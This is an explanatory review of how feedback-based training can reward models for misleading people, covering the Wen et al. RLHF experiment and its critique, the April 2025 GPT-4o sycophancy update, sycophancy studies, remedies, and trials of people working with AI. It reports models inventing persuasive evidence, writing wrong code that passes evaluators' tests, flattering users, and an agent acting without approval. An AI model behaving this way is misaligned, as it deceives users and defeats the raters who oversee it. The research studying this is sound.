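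They trained the reading model, based on Llama-2-7B, with two reward models. One had learned from people's verdicts on similar arguments, and the other from general preferences on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. For programs, the reward depended only on whether the code passed the two easiest tests. This imitated the researchers' evaluators, who had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study.

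Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, with the passage in front of them. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program, which they could run. Neither group knew whether an output came from the model before or after reinforcement learning, and both were paid more for correct judgments.

| | Reading, specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programs |
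|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval, in percentage points | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
| Wrong verdicts | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that people approved | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' answers were hardly more correct than before, but people approved of them more often. With the specific reward, readers did worse than chance. The evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds, compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so they were not being lazy.

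After training, the reading model's arguments for wrong answers contained more convincing made-up evidence and fewer contradictions. The wrong programs became harder to read and more likely to pass the tests that evaluators wrote. One passed all of an evaluator's tests but only 26.8 percent of the full set. The original model's program for the same problem passed 58.3 percent of the full set, but its clearer structure made the error easy to find.

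As a control, Wen and colleagues trained models with rewards only for correct answers or for programs that passed every test. Correctness rose, while approval rose only slightly or fell. People approved of far fewer wrong outputs than after training on the flawed rewards. The effect therefore comes mostly from the choice of reward, not from reinforcement learning itself.

### Objections to the experiment

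These were small models from 2023, and later work has cast doubt on the reading results in particular. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a post by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll for the ICLR 2026 blog track, describes serious flaws in the training code. The code cut the passages, which averaged about 5,000 tokens, to fewer than 500. By GPT-4o's estimate, this made 86 to 88 percent of the questions impossible to answer. The reward models were never given the passage, so they could score an argument only on how it sounded.

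Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward, but used the newer Llama 3.1 and gave both the model and the reward model the full text. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent, whereas in the original experiment it had gone from about 52 to about 50 percent. When they cut the text again but kept their other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the improvement came from access to the text.

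Wen and colleagues' reply appears in another version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?* They argue that training software commonly cuts long texts, and that a reward model that isn't given the passage represents real people who don't have time to check a long document.

The reply is partly convincing, because hurried raters do judge answers without checking the sources. But the original figures probably exaggerate what would happen in a well-run project. The criticism of the programming results is weaker. The code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions, and a tight limit on program length may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs, but Chandna and colleagues did not rerun that training or repeat any of the human evaluations. They accept that training on feedback can reward a model for misleading people, and say this has happened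 in real products that optimized for user feedback.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In spring 2025, OpenAI combined several changes to GPT-4o in one update, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own.

According to OpenAI, the combined update generally did well in automated tests. The small number of users who received it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, though some were more concerned about its tone and style than about flattery. No test in the release process measured sycophancy.

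OpenAI therefore had to weigh good numbers against a vague impression, and it decided to launch. The release began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. The new version flattered users and also validated their doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. On Sunday the company changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

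The A/B test was unlikely to reveal the fault because it measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and how much people used the product. Like the new training signal, these measures largely favored responses that people liked immediately. OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (2025), that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

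It also changed its release process. Problems with a model's behavior can now block a launch even when the A/B test looks good, and testers' impressions carry more weight. The company said it would add tests for sycophancy and consider an early trial for users who volunteer. It later changed its training too. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) notes that the documentation for GPT-5 describes a reward signal aimed at reducing sycophancy.

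### Sycophancy in newer models

Researchers use the word "sycophancy" for several kinds of behavior. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measures three of them across the stages of training: how often a model gives up a correct answer under pressure, how often it repeats the user's opinion, and how far it goes to protect the user's self-image. Only the first directly measures lost accuracy.

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) compares 102 models from 17 companies, including Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.6 Flash. Every model gave users more supporting than opposing considerations, with no trend between older and newer models. A language model counted the considerations. A supportive answer may be right, so the result shows a general leaning rather than an error rate.

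Gubailovsky, in *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, reports on a Stanford study which found that the newest models had almost stopped inventing references, but that sycophancy was one of three weaknesses that had worsened over the years. Progress on one kind of accuracy evidently does not ensure progress on another.

*AI 아첨이란 무엇인가* (Lee, 2026) describes an experiment, published in *Science* in March 2026, that helps explain why sycophancy persists. Stanford researchers compared 11 models with people who gave advice on the same personal situations. The models' responses approved of the user's actions 49 percentage points more often than people's did. For about 2,000 Reddit stories in which most readers had blamed the writer, the models' responses supported the writer 51 percent of the time.

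In further experiments with 2,405 people, those who talked to a flattering AI became more convinced that they were right and less willing to apologize. They also trusted it more and were more inclined to use it again. A company that trained its model on trust or return visits would therefore reward the flattery.

### Signs and remedies

No single measurement catches all of these faults, but each one leaves a sign that developers can look for.

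| Fault | Sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Confident wording hides errors | Raters report fewer errors in confident answers, but experts do not | Give raters the sources and time to read them |
| Liking affects judgments of accuracy | Accuracy scores rise and fall with tone or relevance | Score accuracy separately, claim by claim |
| Longer answers win | Ratings rise with length, but accuracy does not | Compare answers of similar length, or deduct points for length |
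| Arguments persuade without being right | Approval rises, but results on questions with known answers do not | Reward checkable correctness, and help raters find errors |
| The model gives in to users | It drops a correct answer when the user objects | Test for this before release, and penalize false agreement |
| Problems appear only later | Satisfaction falls once users see the result | Ask for a judgment after the outcome |

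The experiment by Chandna and colleagues provides the clearest measure of how much access to sources helps. Training reached 72 percent accuracy with the full text available and stayed near chance without it. But the judge was a reward model, so the benefit to human raters could be larger or smaller. Wen and colleagues kept their time limits fixed, so their study cannot show how much more time would help.

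Hosking and colleagues found that when workers checked an answer for errors first, their overall scores reflected almost every kind of error more closely. A checklist can therefore improve an overall rating, but it is not enough when workers check in a hurry. The workers who missed most of the errors in authoritative answers did so while answering a separate question about facts.

Matching answers by length, as in the training for factual accuracy described earlier, prevents a model's answers from being preferred just because they are longer. It doesn't control for tone or agreement. An earlier study of direct preference optimization also found that correcting for length did not stop over-optimization.

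A second model can write critiques that point out possible errors for a rater to check. Wen and colleagues list critiques among the aids for raters, along with generated test cases and debates between two models, but note that most studies have not tried such aids on subtle, misleading errors.

In their programming experiment, people approved 48 of every 100 wrong programs after training. As a rough estimate, a critic that found the error in half of those programs, and persuaded the rater each time, would reduce the number to 24. The benefit would be smaller if the critic missed the same errors as people. In the logic and mathematics experiments described earlier, even GPT-5.2, which had the correct solutions, often failed to locate errors. False alarms would also lead raters to reject some correct programs.

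Wen and colleagues tested a detector that reads a model's internal activity. It was almost perfect at recognizing bad programs from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write them, but it did little better than chance on programs from the team's own experiment. Catching planted faults is therefore weak evidence that a detector will catch accidental ones.

**A penalty for false agreement.** Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing sycophancy. In the example with 55 percent of raters, a penalty of 0.2 points cancels the agreeing reply's advantage. The model then agrees 20 percent of the time, the same rate as before training. They have not tested this minimal penalty, but they cite a 2024 study in which a similar one reduced sycophancy in best-of-n selection. Any such penalty requires software that detects both a false belief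 and agreement with it. A model may learn to exploit the software's mistakes, for instance by endorsing the belief indirectly.

### Judging after the outcome is known

A shopper may be delighted with a chatbot's advice until the television arrives. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, therefore moved the judgment to a later point. Their chatbot could see the features and prices of three products, while the customer had to ask about them. Training then followed these steps:

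1. A simulated customer with a requirement, such as 8K resolution, talks to the chatbot and decides whether to buy.
2. The simulation reveals whether the product meets the requirement.
3. A larger language model, acting as the customer, compares two such experiences and chooses the better one.
4. The chatbot learns from these choices.

For comparison, the researchers trained another chatbot on judgments made before step 2. In one example, this chatbot claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. The chatbot trained with hindsight correctly said that none of the options had 8K resolution.

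The researchers then tested both chatbots with 200 people, who rated the service from 1 to 5 before and after learning the outcome. The benefit score is −1 for buying a product that fails the requirement, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for the cheapest suitable product.

| | Trained on immediate judgments | Trained on judgments after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
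| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regretted the decision | 64% | 23% |

The immediate ratings in the first row are almost the same, so a company that collected only those ratings would have had no reason to prefer the better chatbot. People using the other chatbot would, on average, have been better off buying nothing.

Hindsight works because the chatbot's words cannot change the outcome that the judge sees. But the method needs an outcome that someone can observe or simulate. It is easy to check whether a television has 8K resolution, but the effects of career advice may take years to appear and have many other causes. The training judgments also came from a model, although the final test used real people.

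### Why human feedback is still worth having

Human feedback does not have to make a model less accurate. In Chandna and colleagues' experiment, the reward that raised accuracy to 72 percent came from a model trained on ordinary human preferences. It worked once the generative model and its judge had the text. In Shapira and colleagues' tests, reward models favored the correction on most prompts, and where they did, selecting for high scores reduced sycophancy. The bias affected a third of prompts, which is serious, but the reward was still a useful signal on the rest.

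Replacing people with automatic checks would solve only part of the problem. A program can confirm that code passes its tests, but not that the user wanted that code. LLM judges have biases too, such as the preference, described earlier, for better formatting over a repaired error. Shapira and colleagues suggest supervision based on written rules to avoid raters' biases, but someone still has to decide what to reward.

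People also noticed the fault in GPT-4o that the automated tests had missed. Expert testers sensed it before launch, and user feedback was among the evidence that led OpenAI to withdraw the update. The company still considers ratings useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong.

People tend to praise errors that flatter them, so complaints are often better evidence about accuracy than praise is. Developers should therefore rely on approval mainly for matters of taste, such as tone.

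## Measuring whether the feedback improved relevance and accuracy

After changing a model or product in response to feedback, a developer has to decide what counts as an improvement before measuring whether the change helped. Users' approval alone doesn't show that it helped, because approval can rise while accuracy stays the same or falls.

### Four outcomes

Suppose the tenant with a dog gets a lease summary from a new version of the chatbot. It could be better than the old one in four ways:

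- **Liking:** the tenant gives it a higher rating.
- **Judged preference:** a rater or an LLM judge prefers it to the old summary.
- **Correctness:** its statements about the lease are true.
- **The person's result:** the tenant avoids signing a lease that forbids the dog.

The last outcome depends on the tenant as well as the summary, because a correct and relevant summary doesn't help a tenant who skips the sentence about pets.

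Developers often take one of these outcomes as a sign of another. *A Good Plan is Hard to Find* (2025) tested this assumption with 126 people, who used plans written by language models to answer 300 multi-step questions. The researchers recorded 4,388 attempts to carry out a plan and 5,584 comparisons between plans. People's preferences did not accurately predict which plans helped, and people succeeded about as often with plans they had rejected as with those they had preferred. They tended to prefer plans that were short or resembled the question, but neither feature predicted success.

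LLM judges can overlook a repaired error, as described earlier, and can also approve failed work. In *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026), AI agents spent a simulated day as an employee, with other models playing their coworkers. Each task had human-reviewed criteria, such as not promising a customer something before a manager agrees. Five models then read 446 of these days without the criteria and judged whether the agent had handled the day well. Four of the models each objected to only 22 to 38 percent of the failed days. On two of those days, an agent offered an advertiser a replacement time slot without the sales manager's approval. The judges approved both days in all 30 readings, and in 19 they mentioned the offer and considered it right.

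### What each kind of test can establish

| Test | How it works | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out test set | Both versions answer questions that the developer did not use in training or tuning | Correctness | Whether people would use the answers well |
| Blind comparison | Raters compare outputs without knowing which version wrote them | Judged preference, or correctness if experts check the facts | Whether the person who wanted the output benefits |
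| A/B test | Users of a product randomly receive one of two versions | Liking and behavior, such as keeping an edit | Correctness, unless someone checks a sample |
| Randomized trial | Researchers randomly assign people with a defined task to different kinds of help | The person's result | Whether the effect holds for other people, tasks and models |

An A/B test is also a randomized experiment, so it could establish any of the four outcomes if the company measured them. In practice, companies mostly measure what their software records, which is how the flattering GPT-4o update could do well in an A/B test.

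A test set loses its value if the model has already seen the answers. Withholding individual questions is not enough, because two questions about the same document can share an answer. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, therefore put items with shared content either all in the training set or all in the test set. They also withheld two of their eight data sets entirely to test their methods on unfamiliar material. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, used unpublished medical cases. The physicians who scored the answers did not know whether a doctor or an AI system had written them.

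Evaluators should also run each question several times. The best agent in CoworkerBench completed 84.0 percent of tasks in at least one of three attempts but only 50.0 percent in all three. The lower figure matters more to someone who delegates a task once and cannot take back a mistaken email.

Finally, the comparison should isolate the effect of the feedback. In the eBay experiment, training on five-star translations seemed to work until the researchers compared it with training on a random selection. A developer who adds feedback, new data and a longer system prompt in one release will not know which one caused the change.

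### How many outputs to check

Small samples produce differences by chance. Suppose the old version makes an error in 20 percent of its outputs, and the developer hopes that the new one makes an error in 15 percent. The number of outputs to check from each version is approximately:

**n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²**

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates. The number 1.96 corresponds to the 5 percent significance level, which means that if the versions were equally good, the test would report a difference only 5 percent of the time. The number 0.84 corresponds to 80 percent power, an 80 percent chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. The calculation is:

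- (1.96 + 0.84)² = 7.84
- 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.15 × 0.85 = 0.2875
- (0.20 − 0.15)² = 0.0025
- n = 7.84 × 0.2875 / 0.0025 ≈ 900

The developer therefore needs about 900 outputs from each version. With 100 from each, chance would typically shift the difference by about 5 points, as much as the improvement. Detecting an improvement half that size, from 20 to 17.5 percent, would take about 3,800 outputs from each version.

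Giving both versions the same requests can reduce the number of requests needed. If the new version fixes errors on 10 percent of requests and introduces errors on 5 percent, the error rate again falls by 5 points, but about 470 requests are enough to detect the drop. Requests that both versions get right, or both get wrong, don't add noise to the comparison.

An A/B test usually needs more outputs, because each user contributes several and these tend to resemble one another. Someone who always asks about tax law may get mostly wrong answers, while someone who asks for recipes gets mostly right ones. If each user contributes m outputs, the developer should multiply the sample size by:

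**1 + (m − 1) × ρ**

The intraclass correlation, ρ, is 0 if outputs for the same user are no more alike than those for different users, and 1 if each user's outputs are all right or all wrong. With 10 outputs per user and a ρ of 0.05, the factor is 1.45, so each group needs about 1,300 outputs from 130 users. If ρ is 0.2, each group needs about 2,500 outputs from 250 users. Collecting more outputs from each user helps much less than recruiting more users. With 100 outputs per user and a ρ of 0.05, each group would need about 5,400 outputs, though from only 54 users.

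### A trial in Kenyan clinics

Clustering by clinician affected a large medical trial that measured several of the four outcomes separately. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, studied 103 clinical officers, practitioners with a three-year diploma, at 16 clinics in Kenya. They gave 52 randomly chosen officers a language model that commented on their notes during consultations. They randomized clinicians instead of patients because a clinician who had used the model with one patient would probably remember its advice when seeing the next.

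| Outcome | Result with the model compared with no model |
|---|---|
| Experts rated the treatment plan appropriate | Odds 1.71 times as high (95% interval 1.25 to 2.34) |
| Patients' median satisfaction | 4.0 in both groups |
| Treatment failure within 14 days | 2.2% compared with 2.0%; adjusted odds 0.77 times as high (0.55 to 1.08) |

The raw and adjusted figures for treatment failure point in opposite directions. The adjusted figure accounts for differences between clinicians and clinics, which were large. One clinic had 1,088 patients in the group with the model and 401 in the other, while another had 90 and 585. If some clinics see sicker patients, the raw percentages can mislead. Even the adjusted result is compatible with no effect. Detecting modest differences in rarer events, such as deaths and hospital admissions, could take more than 100,000 patients.

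Experts' ratings alone would have made the model look like a clear success, but patients did not clearly benefit. One possible reason is that clinicians often did not use its advice. In 1,000 consultations where the model raised a serious alert, experts rated 92 percent of the alerts definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, but clinicians fully followed the advice in only 19.5 percent.

### Are people and models better together?

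A person working with a model may do better than they would alone but worse than the model would alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) makes these two comparisons separately in a meta-analysis of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023, most of which used older kinds of AI. It reports the results as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

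| Person and AI together, compared with | Effect (g) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| The person alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| The better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The better of the two, when choosing between options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The better of the two, when creating content | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The better of the two, when that was the person | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
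| The better of the two, when that was the AI | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

The gain for creating content is based on only 34 of the 370 effect sizes and could be zero, but it differs significantly from the loss for decisions. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that someone making a picture or text can supply the idea and leave the routine parts to the AI. In most of the decision experiments, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, then the person chose between the two answers.

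That choice takes skill. In experiments by Cabrera and colleagues, people who judged whether hotel reviews were fake were right 55 percent of the time alone, compared with 73 percent for the AI and 69 percent for the two together. When the task was identifying birds, people alone were right 81 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent and the two together 90 percent. People who are better than the AI at a task are probably also better at noticing when it is wrong.

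Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) have since repeated their analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*, which covers 420 papers. People working with AI again did better than people alone (effect size +0.53) but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone (−0.35). Results were better when people and AI handled different parts of the task. AI agents selected the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so some errors are likely. The −0.35 estimate comes from only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes because most experiments never tested the AI alone.

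### The public and medical chatbots

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested how much accuracy can be lost in a conversation. They gave 1,298 people in the UK written medical scenarios and asked which conditions might explain the symptoms and what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Participants used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, except for a control group, who used whatever they normally would, mostly web search.

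| Stage | At least one relevant condition |
|---|---|
| Model received the whole scenario | 91% to 99%, depending on the model |
| Model mentioned it in conversation with a participant | 66% to 73% |
| Participant included it in the final answer | Under 34.5% |

The control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition, so people were less accurate with the chatbots than with their usual methods. All groups were about equally good at choosing what to do, with 43 percent of choices correct overall.

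Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16, the first message left out information the model needed, and the participant mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those. Participants also had trouble picking out the right suggestions. The models proposed an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34 percent were correct, and participants' final lists were only slightly better at 39 percent.

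Two cheaper tests did not predict these failures. The models' scores on medical exam questions were largely unrelated to how well people did with them. Simulated patients did better than the real participants, and their results were only weakly related to those of the real participants. This is a reason to be cautious about the many experiments described earlier that used simulated users. The three models date from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions, but only a trial with real people would show whether that solves the problem.

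### Doctors with an AI colleague

In an early trial, published in 2024, doctors scored little better with a language model than without one, even though they know which details matter. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes the trial, in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. Those who could use the model had a median score of 76 percent, compared with 74 percent for those who could not, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the group without it. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarizes a trial on decisions about patient care, published in 2025, in which physicians using GPT-4 scored higher but took longer.

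Everett and colleagues gave the collaboration more structure. Their version of GPT-4 wrote its own assessment of a case, compared it with the physician's and commented on where the two disagreed. Seventy US physicians completed 254 cases. They scored 85 percent when they saw the AI's opinion first and 82 percent when they answered first, compared with 75 percent without AI. The AI alone did not score significantly higher than either group of physicians who used it. The paper gives the AI's score as 87 percent in the results section and 90 percent in the abstract.

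The 75 percent is the answer-first group's score before they consulted the AI, so part of their improvement may have come from taking a second look. The AI's opinion was also less independent than planned, because the AI seems to have taken the physician's answer into account before forming its own, despite its instructions.

### Programming and office work

People can misjudge how much time AI saves them, as well as how accurate it is. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had 16 experienced programmers complete 246 tasks in projects they knew well, and randomly allowed or forbade AI tools for each task. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) reports that the programmers believed afterwards that AI had made them 20 percent faster, but they had taken 19 percent longer with it.

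The tools have improved since then. METR (2026) ran a second experiment with 57 programmers, 10 of them from the first. With AI, the returning programmers took 18 percent less time (95% interval 38 percent less to 9 percent more) and the new ones took 4 percent less (15 percent less to 9 percent more). METR thinks the real gain is probably larger, because 30 to 50 percent of the programmers held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. Randomizing programmers instead of tasks would prevent this, but the keenest AI users might refuse to take part, and the experiment would need more participants.

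CoworkerBench tested late-2026 models on office work. Professionals who did the simulated workdays alone met 39.6 percent of the criteria, and an AI assistant raised this by 20.2 points. The average agent working alone scored higher than the combined group of professionals with and without assistants. It led by 26 points on technical criteria, but by only 1 point, a difference that could be zero, on discretion and fairness, such as keeping a confidence. The comparison favors the agents because the professionals were new to the company and worked against a clock running at eight times normal speed.

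People can produce better work with AI without learning anything. In *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues had 573 consultants attempt data-science tasks outside their expertise. Those with ChatGPT scored higher than the control group but lower than expert data scientists. Afterwards, they were no better at answering technical questions without ChatGPT.

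### Learning when to trust the model

People can learn to recognize an unreliable assistant, but they need to find out whether its answers were right. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss difficult science and logic questions with a chatbot. When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, they came to follow the chatbot 67 percent of the time if it had always been right and 21 percent of the time if it had always been wrong. When they didn't see the correct answers, the figures were 38 percent and 48 percent, respectively.

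Most experiments on people and AI do not tell participants the correct answers. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) reexamined the 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis and found that only 10 did. When the AI explained its advice and people also learned the correct answers, people and AI together tended to do better than the better of the two alone (+0.30, though the interval includes zero). With explanations but no correct answers, they did worse (−0.31). No experiment varied the feedback, so other differences between the studies may explain the gap.

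A well-informed person can still combine two opinions badly. Suppose a web page makes answer A seem 70 percent likely, and the person also has an independent clue that favors answer B by three to one. Together, these make A 44 percent likely, so the person should choose B. If an AI system has read the same page and recommends A, its advice adds no new evidence, but a person who counts it as new will put A at 64 percent and choose wrongly. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Ozdaglar, 2026) shows mathematically that such double counting can make people less accurate as the AI becomes more capable. Trusting the AI too little can partly cancel the error.

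### The cost of checking

Checking a model's output can use up the time that the model saves. *AI-driven Software Development* (2026) notes that METR attributed the slowdown in its first experiment partly to the effort of reviewing and correcting suggestions. In Wilkins (2026), *AI Is Still So Riddled With Errors*, Karen Feigh, a professor of cognitive engineering, explains that this effort is hard to limit because people usually know when something they are writing is finished, but someone checking does not know whether there is an error, where it might be or what it would look like.

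Suppose a person takes 60 minutes to write a report by hand. Requesting a draft from a model takes 5 minutes and checking it takes 30, and the person has to discard 20 percent of drafts and write the report by hand. The expected time is 5 + 30 + 0.2 × 60 = 47 minutes. If checking took 45 minutes, the total would be 62, and the person would be better off without the draft. Reducing the share of bad drafts from 20 to 15 percent saves only 3 minutes. Linking each claim to its source saves 10 minutes if it cuts checking time from 30 minutes to 20.

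People may also check AI output less when checking is difficult. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites research in which people deferred to AI more often when its output was harder to verify.

### When participation makes answers worse

In the hotel-review experiment, people overruled an AI system that was more accurate than they were, which made the results less accurate. Wrong advice can do far more harm when people would have been right without it. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

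| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These figures show that expertise only partly protects radiologists from being misled. Because the researchers wrote the suggestions themselves and made many of them wrong, the figures do not measure how often a real system would mislead radiologists.

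The same problem affects people whose job is to judge AI outputs. Shi and colleagues had 416 raters answer questions such as whether an agent's plan was unsafe or a statement was true, and combined three raters' answers for each item. Some raters worked alone, while others saw three candidate answers from a Claude Sonnet model. Overall accuracy hardly changed (62.5 percent without help and 61.7 percent with it), but accuracy on the items the model got wrong fell from 36.7 to 20.6 percent. Other raters had help from a Gemini model that split the question into parts and filled in most of them. Overall accuracy rose to 64.5 percent with this help, but accuracy on the items that model got wrong fell from 36.2 to 21.8 percent. The researchers did not assign the kinds of help at random, so other differences may have contributed.

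Raters are most valuable on those items. Without help, they were right and the Sonnet model wrong on 12.7 percent of all items, so always choosing the right source would have raised accuracy from the model's 65.3 percent to 78.0 percent. But rules that chose between the human and model answers by their confidence did no better on average than relying on whichever source was more accurate overall.

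Developers who give raters AI help should therefore measure accuracy separately on the items that the model gets right and wrong. Suppose a model is right on 90 percent of items, and its help raises raters' accuracy on those items from 80 to 92 percent but lowers it on the rest from 40 to 20 percent. Overall accuracy rises from 76 to 85 percent, even though raters catch only half as many of the model's errors.
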